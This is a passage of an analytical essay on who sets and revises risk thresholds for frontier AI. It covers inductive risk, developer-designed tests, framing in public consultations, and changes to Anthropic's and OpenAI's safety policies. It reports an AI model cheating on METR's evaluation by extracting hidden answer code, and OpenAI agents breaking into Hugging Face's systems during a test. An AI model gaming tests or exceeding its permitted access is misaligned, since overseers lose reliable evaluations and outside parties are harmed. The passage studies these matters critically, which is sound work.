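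In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, went further than the letter and asked companies to start slowing down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with other countries. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, and he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

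Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defends this range as a middle way. He argues that building AI too fast is reckless, while not building it either deprives people of its benefits, which he thinks could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, or leaves AI to authoritarian governments. The concern about authoritarian governments applies only if one company or country stops alone, and Amodei himself proposes international agreement on the pace. His case against a worldwide ban has to rely on the lost benefits, and whether cures are worth the danger is a question about aims.

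In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) argues that people can change the size of the risk, so they should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, a claim Amodei asserts more than he argues for. If it can't, a choice only between ways of building AI includes no safe option. However, Amodei presents his legislative proposals as a minimum, so a legislature could adopt them and add stricter rules.

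The fourth proposal is the White House accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord accommodates people who want companies to build AI under audit, but not people who want them to build it later or never. This is probably because Trump did not want a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had rejected Amodei's idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

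The table compares the four:

| Proposal | While people disagree | Never build | Build later | Build under audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody may build superintelligence | Yes | Yes, once both conditions hold | Not by itself |
| Pacing the Frontier | Companies keep building | Not mentioned, though the tools might help | Yes, if governments use the tools | Partly, as stronger oversight |
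| We Must Pace the Frontier | Companies keep building, but more slowly if they agree to | No | Yes, perhaps by a year or two | Yes |
| White House accord | Companies keep building | No | No | Yes |

The proposals cover a wide range of aims, which counts in Christiano's favour. People who want a ban could say so, and tens of thousands signed a proposal for one. The government took up a much narrower range. Of the four proposals, the president signed only the accord, which offers the fewest aims.

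The agenda-setter model is also a reason to interpret public support for the accord cautiously. If the public wants 60 and the default is 10, most people will prefer an audit rule at 25 to the default. Majority support for the accord in a poll would therefore not show that people prefer auditing to a slowdown, unless respondents were also asked about a slowdown.

Reversing the default, as the Future of Life Institute wants, would not automatically solve this. Suppose the prohibition counts as 100 on the scale and an ordinary majority could lift it. A setter who offered 25 as the only alternative would win, as the last row of the first table shows. The Institute's two conditions would make the ban harder to lift, because a majority that disliked it could not end it alone. But they do so by giving scientists a veto, and a citizen who wants 25, or even 60, could be stuck with 100.

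Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. One can share his worry without doubting Amodei's sincerity. Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendent asks for a bigger budget than the voters want, even though he may sincerely believe in education.

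### Whether a wider menu is possible

A possible defence of these proposals is that any list of options has to be finite, and that offering options nobody can carry out is pointless. The flying club could not have voted on hundreds of thousands of fleets, and an open letter listing every possible AI policy would have had few readers or signatories. Romer and Rosenthal also argue that letting someone control the agenda always produces a decision. With open competition, a majority may prefer a second option to the first, a third to the second, and the first to the third, so that no option can beat all the others.

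There is a good defence of the letter. Its organisers needed signatures from people who disagreed about a ban, and anyone who wanted a stronger letter was free to write one. They were also trying to make more options feasible. A slowdown or a ban would not work today, but governments could offer their citizens either one if they could check whether rivals had slowed down.

The reply is less convincing when it comes from a government. Keeping a list of options short means leaving some out, but that doesn't justify leaving out "never", "later" and "under audit", because a legislature could debate all three in one sitting. It could also state what will happen if none of them passes.

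Feasibility is the stronger half of the reply, because a slowdown would probably need both the United States and China, and neither seemed willing in September 2026. Trump had refused, and Alberto reports that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. These refusals limit what a company can achieve, but they are the two governments' own choices. If an American official leaves a slowdown out of the options because Washington would never agree to it, the official hasn't given citizens a reason against slowing down.

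## Checking who decides that a threshold has been crossed and who can change it

Suppose a legislature does debate every option, and citizens choose a firm limit that bars companies from selling any model that can break into well-defended networks on its own. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular model can do that. If a company may sell until someone proves that its model is over the limit, and nobody can run a conclusive test, the limit will never stop a sale. Whoever sets the standard of proof can therefore undo what the citizens chose, and so can anyone allowed to rewrite the limit when a model is about to reach it.

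### Inductive risk

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared a test for poison in a drug with a test for defects in a batch of belt buckles. A sensible inspector would want much stronger evidence before passing the drug.

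Heather Douglas added in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists face inductive risk before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists examined slides of rats' livers, and some slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts the borderline cases as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous than one who doesn't. A regulator who sees only the final tumour rate can't tell which choice the pathologist made.

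The philosopher Faik Kurtulmuş shows in *Science-Based Policymaking* (2026) how such choices can defeat a policy. A government has resolved to close factories that harm public health, and it asks scientists about a factory that emits a gas called X. Perhaps nobody has studied X. The scientists may have some evidence against X but say they don't know, because they mainly want to avoid false alarms. They may have good evidence that X damages mental wellbeing but take "health" to mean physical health. Or they may report only chemicals that harm more than 0.1% of the population, and X harms fewer people. The factory stays open in all four cases, although nobody has lied and the government still wants to close harmful factories.

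Kurtulmuş notes that many philosophers see no problem if the scientists' choices match the public's values. If citizens would also ignore a gas that harms fewer than 0.1% of people, the scientists have left out nothing that citizens wanted, but someone has to find out whether citizens would ignore it.

### Which way doubt counts

A rule about dangerous models can treat doubt in two ways. A company may have to act unless it can rule danger out, or it may have to act only once someone has shown the danger. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, L the loss from selling a dangerous model without safeguards, and C the cost of putting needless safeguards on a harmless one. Safeguards are worth having when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

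p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a company may skip safeguards only if p, the probability that its model is dangerous, is below 5%. This rule suits someone who thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule that requires safeguards only when p is above 95% suits someone who thinks a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. Few voters would say they held that second view, but 95% sounds like an ordinary scientific standard.

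| Chance that the model is dangerous | Act unless danger is ruled out | Act only once danger is shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| 30% | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 70% | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 97% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The two rules give the same result only when the evidence is nearly conclusive, which it seldom is for AI. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news report on Anthropic's safety policy, the company said that its biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one. A company with those results must treat its model as dangerous under the first rule but may treat it as harmless under the second.

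The first rule is not always better. Testers who fail to make a model do something may not have tried hard enough, so a determined sceptic can say that nobody has ruled out the danger for almost any model. If applied strictly enough, the rule would keep a harmless model from hospitals that need it. Deciding how much of that to accept in order to miss fewer dangers involves the kind of trade-off that Christiano leaves to citizens.

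### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI acted on doubt in August 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them
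- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it.

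Twenty-five days later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently discovered ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this proof, the work it stopped on 7 August could have continued for another 25 days with a model that turned out to be above the threshold.

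OpenAI could also have delayed applying the label. The first condition requires flaws in "many" systems, and the published evidence covers only a few, so a company that wanted to sell quickly could have asked for more evidence. OpenAI was cautious and applied the label anyway.

It is harder to tell how OpenAI treated doubt about its safeguards. In the same announcement, it concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help, compared with 59% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also said that other safeguards would catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. But it didn't say what result would have been too low, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI had to rule out serious harm before releasing Astra or only had to find no proof of it.

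OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests it cited, declared the threshold crossed and approved its own safeguards. The Decoder reported in 2025 that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's management makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. OpenAI invited government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra but did not give them a vote.

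### How to score a model that cheats

Outside testers have to make choices of this kind too. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

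| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a law required special safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, roughly a working week. Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring rule but covered under either of the others. Legislators might have spent months debating whether to set the limit at 30 hours or 50, even though the choice of scoring rule mattered far more.

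Each way of scoring has some merit. It seems wrong to give a model credit for stealing the answer, since it has not done the task. But if it could have done the task honestly, counting a failure makes it look less capable than it is. And to someone worried about break-ins, getting at hidden files is itself a dangerous skill. Discarding the attempts avoids having to choose between credit and failure, but it left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks.

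METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself, because of the long-term trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

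METR later had much more access at Anthropic and disagreed with the company about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not met a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. A citizen who wanted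 a limit on automated research would need to know whether the limit applied to individual models or to all of a company's research.

She would also find METR's work hard to check. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot from METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research was going. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up. The risk of helping rivals speed up is real, but redacting for that reason leaves Anthropic deciding how much evidence the public sees.

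### Whether hedged advice avoids the problem

METR did roughly what the philosopher Gregor Betz recommends when it published all three figures for Sol. Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can escape Rudner's conclusion by hedging. An adviser who is unsure whether a model is dangerous doesn't have to call it dangerous or safe. She can give a range, say what follows from each assumption, or report only that she can't exclude the danger. Claims this weak can be beyond reasonable doubt, so she doesn't need to ask how bad it would be if they were wrong. Politicians can then decide what to do about the uncertainty.

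Rudner had already answered the suggestion that advisers report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who says the chance is 30% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 30%, and could be wrong about that. Betz's adviser can give a wider range, such as "between 10% and 60%", but widening the range makes her advice less useful as well as safer. For example, a time horizon of between 13 and 11,400 hours is almost certainly right but too wide to help anyone make a decision.

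An adviser also cannot show the results of every combination when there are many choices. METR could publish a figure for each way of scoring because there were only three. If it had faced ten choices with two options each, it would have needed 1,024 figures, one for each combination. It would have had to select a few, and the selection could favour one policy.

The larger difficulty is that a threshold requires a yes or no answer, so someone must turn the hedged claim into one. Betz would have an honest adviser say exactly this kind of thing: "We cannot rule it out." Those words led to action in August because OpenAI had decided to act even when it was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed. A company that waited for proof would have changed nothing in response to them. Hedging does protect citizens' choice of aims if their representatives decide the answer, but much less if the developer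 does.

### Caution that accumulates, and advisers with motives

Even advisers who share the public's values can mislead it when someone combines their work. Kurtulmuş imagines a coastal city whose citizens want to be moderately cautious about floods. Climate scientists think the chance of a damaging rise in sea level is 15%, and raise this by a fifth to 18% to be safe. Economists expect $125 million of damage if it happens, and raise that by a fifth to $150 million. The city multiplies the two:

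18% × $150 million = $27 million

The central estimates give $18.75 million, so the result is 44% too high. A single 20% margin would have given $22.5 million. Each group was as cautious as the citizens wanted, but their combined margin is larger than the citizens wanted. The error grows with each estimate that is multiplied in. A risk model for a cyberattack might multiply five estimates. If five analysts each add 20%, the result is about two and a half times what it should be, and if each subtracts 20%, it is about a third of what it should be.

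Conversely, a lopsided study can be harmless when other evidence balances it. An influential Imperial College model of Covid-19 left out the economic and psychological harm done by lockdowns. Kurtulmuş argues that this mattered only to the extent that British ministers had no other evidence about that harm. He therefore wants advisory bodies to check the values in the evidence as a whole.

He then drops the assumption that everyone involved wants what the public wants. An adviser can steer a government without saying anything false. In one of his examples, a city can build parks or bike lanes, which are equally good for health. Parks do more for the economy and bike lanes do more for the environment, but the city knows neither fact. Advisers who prefer bike lanes report the health and environmental benefits and don't mention the economy.

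Governments can do this to the public as well, by choosing sympathetic experts and asking only convenient questions. Kurtulmuş points out that these methods work even if the whole process is open, because they affect what evidence exists. A government that says it is "following the science" can also escape blame for a decision it wanted to make anyway.

Kurtulmuş does not discuss AI companies, but a frontier developer both chooses the questions and answers them. Its staff also have a reason to fear false alarms more than missed dangers, since everyone in the company notices when a launch slips by two months but nobody can point to an attack that the delay prevented. This doesn't show that developers distort their evidence, and Kurtulmuş stresses that many scientists and politicians want to serve the public. But it does mean that a citizen can't assume she has heard what she needs to know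 just because everything she was told is true.

### A test designed to get models approved

An AI developer can sometimes gain at the public's expense by choosing which test to run, even if the public knows exactly how the test works. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed the same for a prosecutor who chooses what kind of investigation to run before facing a judge.

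Suppose developers build 90 models, of which 27 are unsafe, and nobody knows which. The public will accept a model's release only if the model has at most a 10% chance of being unsafe. With no test, each model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, so the public rejects them all. With a perfect test whose results everyone sees, the public accepts the 63 safe models (70%).

A developer that is free to design the test can do better. It needs one that passes every safe model and as many unsafe ones as the public will tolerate. If q is the share of unsafe models that pass, the chance that a passing model is unsafe is:

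0.3q ÷ (0.7 + 0.3q)

The share of passing models that are unsafe stays at or below 10% if q is no more than 7/27, or 25.9%. The developer therefore designs a test that passes 7 of the 27 unsafe models. Seventy models pass, exactly 10% of them are unsafe, and the public accepts them all. The approval rate rises from 70% to 77.8%.

The developer has respected the public's limit, but the public has lost everything it could have gained from testing. If 10% is the most risk it will accept, then at 10% the good and the harm must balance, so one unsafe release does as much harm as nine safe ones do good. Counting each safe release as a benefit of 1 gives:

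| Test | Models released | Unsafe models released | Net benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Designed by the developer | 70 | 7 | 63 − (7 × 9) = 0 |

To get seven more releases, the developer has eliminated a benefit of 63. The public could protect itself by insisting on a stricter limit than it needs. If it held firm at 1%, on average fewer than one unsafe model in the 90 would get through. But it would then have to refuse models it would like to have, which is hard to keep up.

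The result depends on strong assumptions. The developer wants every model released, whatever the harm. Only the developer can test the models, and it can adjust the test as finely as it likes, but it must choose the test in advance and report the results truthfully. The public knows that 30% of models are unsafe and how often the test misses an unsafe one, works out the probabilities correctly, and agrees to the release of a model that has exactly a 10% chance of being unsafe.

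Some of these assumptions overstate the developer's power. A real company may not know how often its own test fails, could face lawsuits if its model did harm, and might have its model tested separately by METR. Other assumptions overstate what the public knows, since people seldom hear how many unsafe models a test lets through. If they wrongly believed that the test caught nearly all of them, the developer could pass more than seven and break the limit without anyone noticing.

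The developer also gains only because it can't replace the test after seeing the results. If it could turn any failure into a pass, the public would learn nothing from a pass and, once they realised this, would go back to rejecting all 90 models. A developer that needed permission would therefore have good reason to commit to a test it couldn't change. But AI companies mostly don't need permission, because they can sell models unless somebody stops them, so a company that loosens its own rules risks little more than its reputation.

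### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy is the best-known case of a developer loosening its own rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment, first made in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the automatic pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one at least as good.

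Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models had come close to some thresholds, such as those in biology, but no one could tell whether they had crossed them. It had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that governments would turn them into law, but this had happened only in part, and the Trump administration wanted faster development, not more rules. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if one company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

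In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a published roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic made future promises harder to trust by breaking ones that others had relied on, though he thanks the company for saying openly that it would not keep them. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. TuttoTech reports another worry, that risk could now rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

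Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the changes at Anthropic, thinks that making such specific commitments was the original mistake. Anthropic wrote the first version before anyone knew how its tests would turn out, and a promise to stop at a threshold doesn't protect people much if nobody can tell where the threshold is. This is a good argument for changing how the company decides whether it has reached the threshold. But the biology results didn't require Anthropic to drop the pause, which it could have kept and applied whenever it was unable to rule out the danger. It dropped the pause because of what it expected rivals to do, and better tests would not have removed that reason.

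An earlier change attracted less notice. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards and tests to give early warning before it trained a model that needed the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that Anthropic had released such a model without publishing those tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise. A marked-up document on its website showed the change, but the main list of versions didn't mention it, so an outsider who checked the list could have believed that the promise still held.

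Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy by 8 July 2026, the fourth update in under five months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. But Anthropic now keeps a public archive of the roadmap goals it has completed or meaningfully changed.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI loosened its rules for releasing models and later tightened them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but that after its April 2025 revision it might release even one with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar model. Experts were divided, and several praised OpenAI for publishing an update at all.

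The tightening followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It also said its Preparedness Framework needed to cover more of the training process. By November it was training its most advanced models without live internet access, requiring a written safety case before a model could advance, and holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

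In September 2025, Google DeepMind also widened its framework by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework five months earlier. The two companies had access to much the same research but made opposite changes, so the research alone can't explain both.

### Telling learning from pressure

A company that could never revise its limits would be dangerous. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack that its barriers were too weak, and it stopped work within days. If it had needed a legislature's approval first, the work would have continued while it waited. But a company that can tighten its limits this quickly can usually loosen them as quickly.

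One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the stated reason would persuade someone who earns nothing from the release. A new safeguard that works would persuade her, and so would the discovery that a test gives false alarms. News that a rival is ahead might also persuade her if she agreed with Kaplan about the effects of stopping alone, but she would want to hear from someone with less to gain from that conclusion. She should also ask whether the company changed the limit before or after it knew that its next model would exceed it.

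There is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before loosening a limit than before tightening it: a company that loosens one by mistake may be unable to undo the harm. A company can later relax a limit it tightened by mistake, though people will have waited longer for a useful model, and some may have died if the model would have helped to find medicines. How much stronger the evidence should be depends again on how one weighs the two errors.

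Anthropic's owners now have more to lose from a pause. The company sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts each of its seven co-founders' stakes at more than $20 billion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect Anthropic's mission, can appoint four of the seven directors. But the co-founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model for more safety tests, founders and employees could together neutralise the trust.

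Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that, eleven days after the sale, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and put off training its next one by six weeks, a delay Amodei called costly. This is good evidence that shareholders had not yet taken control of its safety decisions, as critics had feared. Amodei said that no particular danger had prompted the delay in training, so the company used its own judgement and can do the same in deciding when to resume. A citizen who thinks that six weeks is too short, or that medicines are worth more than the extra safety, has no vote on that decision.

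## Checking how the question is put to the public

Anthropic could give her a say by holding a consultation. If it asked whether the delay should last six, eight or ten weeks, she could choose ten. Someone who wants training to wait until a legislature has passed a safety law couldn't choose that, but the company could say it had consulted him. A consultation may let citizens choose an aim, or it may only collect their views on details after the organiser has chosen one. To tell which, a reader has to check the question's wording, the answers on offer, who took part and what they could add.

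### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can change people's answers even when every option is on the list. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes, which one group read about in terms of lives saved and another in terms of deaths:

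| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups were choosing between the same two programmes. Assuming the groups were alike, at most 22% of people would choose the certain option under both wordings, and at most 28% would choose the gamble under both. At least half would therefore change their answer when the wording changed.

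Tversky and Kahneman argue that this happens because people judge results as gains or losses from some starting point, and each additional life saved or lost matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so they take the certain gain. Losing 600 doesn't feel one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so they gamble to avoid the certain loss. Education does little to prevent this, since university faculty and physicians also reversed their choices.

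The effect is real but probably smaller than the first experiment suggested. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with dozens of groups and found an effect about half as large. The psychologist David Mandel has also questioned whether the two wordings mean the same thing, because a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If he is right, the students were less irrational than they seem, but an official who used either wording would still misread what people wanted.

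Two other experiments in the same paper bear directly on how to write a consultation. In one, 150 people made a pair of choices. First they chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. Then they chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the chance. The most popular pair of answers, which 73% gave, amounts to this:

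- a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760

Only 3% gave the opposite pair of answers, which amounts to a better deal in every respect:

- a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750

When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined deals to another group, all 86 people chose the better one. A regulator who asks about the benefits of AI on one page and its dangers on another could similarly end up with a policy that nobody would have chosen as a whole.

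The other experiment concerned the word "if". Most people preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman then described the same two prospects in stages. There was a 10% chance that a dangerous virus was involved, and if it was, one programme meant a sure loss of 75 lives and the other an 80% chance of losing 100. Most people now preferred the second programme, answering as if the virus were certain to be involved. A consultation that asks what a company should do "if criminals get around the safeguards" may likewise lead people to ignore how likely that is.

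### Kelly's challenge and Ivanković's reply

The philosopher Jamie Kelly explained what this means for democracy in *Framing Democracy* (2012). As Ivanković recounts the argument, many philosophers defend democratic debate partly because they think it leads to good decisions. If people decide differently when someone rewords the question, at least one of the decisions is a mistake. Anyone who defends democracy by its results therefore has to show how it corrects such mistakes.

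Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts doesn't avoid the problem. Ivanković points out that Christiano brings in experts because citizens are short of time, whereas framing can mislead people who have all the time they need. Citizens in Christiano's scheme also have to express their aims correctly, and politicians have to understand them, and a badly put question can lead either group to get this wrong.

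Kelly gives the example of a legislator who wants more revenue. She can propose to "raise taxes by 2 percent over last year", or to "maintain the same rate of increase (2 percent) as in previous year". Kelly expects the second to win more support because people like things to stay as they are. (The two are not quite equivalent, since only the second reveals that taxes rose last year as well. A voter could reasonably take some reassurance from that.)

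Ivanković accepts most of this and replies that nobody can avoid framing. Someone has to design the ballot, word the referendum and decide what a meeting discusses first. He describes student occupations whose members prided themselves on letting everyone speak for as long as they liked. The organisers often put the items they thought important first on the agenda, knowing that everyone would be exhausted by the end of a session lasting several hours. Participants could challenge the order, but few wanted to spend the evening on procedure.

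If somebody is going to frame the question anyway, Ivanković thinks it should be someone with a recognised role who understands how framing works. He calls these specialists "democracy architects". They would remove wording that triggers a known bias, warn citizens about other people's framing and help politicians, who are also susceptible to framing. He would hold them to account as Christiano does other experts, so rival specialists could expose an architect who missed a strong framing effect in a referendum question.

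One worry is that this gives professional persuaders an official position. Ivanković replies that they already work for parties, lobbyists and the media, and that a public debate about framing would expose their work to more criticism than it gets now. This reply is persuasive when a specialist's drafts and reasons are public, but less so when she works for an AI company and shows her drafts only to her manager.

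A specialist could easily deal with the disease problem by printing both wordings side by side. But the citizen who thinks no private company should sell a tool for breaking into networks needs another option, and better wording won't give her one. Ivanković would let his architects arrange the whole setting of a debate, so they could add that option or leave it out. If they left it out, rival specialists trained to look for biased phrasing might not notice.

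Kelly suggests insulating some decisions from framing effects through judicial review and expert review of risks. That may prevent mistakes, but it also moves decisions away from the people whose aims are at stake. Ivanković would rather have citizens take part directly more often, because he expects practice to make them better at noticing how others frame questions.

### Whether argument weakens the effect

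Christiano proposed countering framing with open argument between opponents, and some experimental evidence supports this. The political scientist James Druckman found in 2004 that framing effects shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when people heard the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had read it. Talking only to people who had read the same version reduced the effects less.

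Later work is more mixed. Dennis Chong and Druckman reported in 2010 that when people hear competing messages at different times, they tend to give more weight to the latest. That gives whoever writes a consultation an advantage, since their wording is usually the last thing people read before they answer. Ivanković also thinks the evidence Kelly reviewed on competition between frames is inconclusive.

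Druckman's 2004 experiments also compared only competing descriptions of the same options. Someone who saw both versions of the disease problem could work out that they describe the same programmes, but would not learn from them about a third programme omitted from both.

### What opinion surveys on AI can show

In 2023 the heads of several AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares how different groups responded to this sentence:

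| Group | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| 1,001 US voters, 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | about 40% |
| 89 people at a Harvard event, before it | 93% |
| The same 89 people, after it | 96% |

The wording was identical, so it can't explain the gap between 40% and 93%. People who spend an evening at an event about AI risk are probably more worried about it than most students. An organiser who wanted strong support for the statement could therefore get it by inviting volunteers, without changing the question. The event changed total agreement very little, though the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

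A government also learns little about what to do from people's agreement with the statement. Someone who wants an immediate ban can agree with it, and so can someone who wants companies to regulate themselves while governments pay for research. Neither had to say what they would give up. By Christiano's standard, they have expressed a concern but have not chosen an aim.

A government learns more from surveys that mention a trade-off. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. But someone who wants companies to stop altogether and someone who would accept a month's delay can both say yes to that question. A poll that the Future of Life Institute published that October included the option of stopping. In that poll, 64% of American adults thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until it was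 proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it.

The two results are compatible. Someone who wants audits and reporting rules can cite the 80%, while the Institute, which wants a prohibition, can cite the 64%. But the 64%, like the Institute's statement, combines people who want superhuman AI later with people who never want it, without showing how many are in each group.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less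 concerned about present harms. Overall, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide up. Institutions are different, because a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose what goes in it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since citizens may still care about biased decisions while being consulted only about catastrophes.

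### The OECD's survey on thresholds

The most direct attempt to ask who should set limits for AI came from the OECD, working with researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 experts to take part in the autumn of 2024, and 166 did. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On who should set thresholds, the average scores were:

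| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
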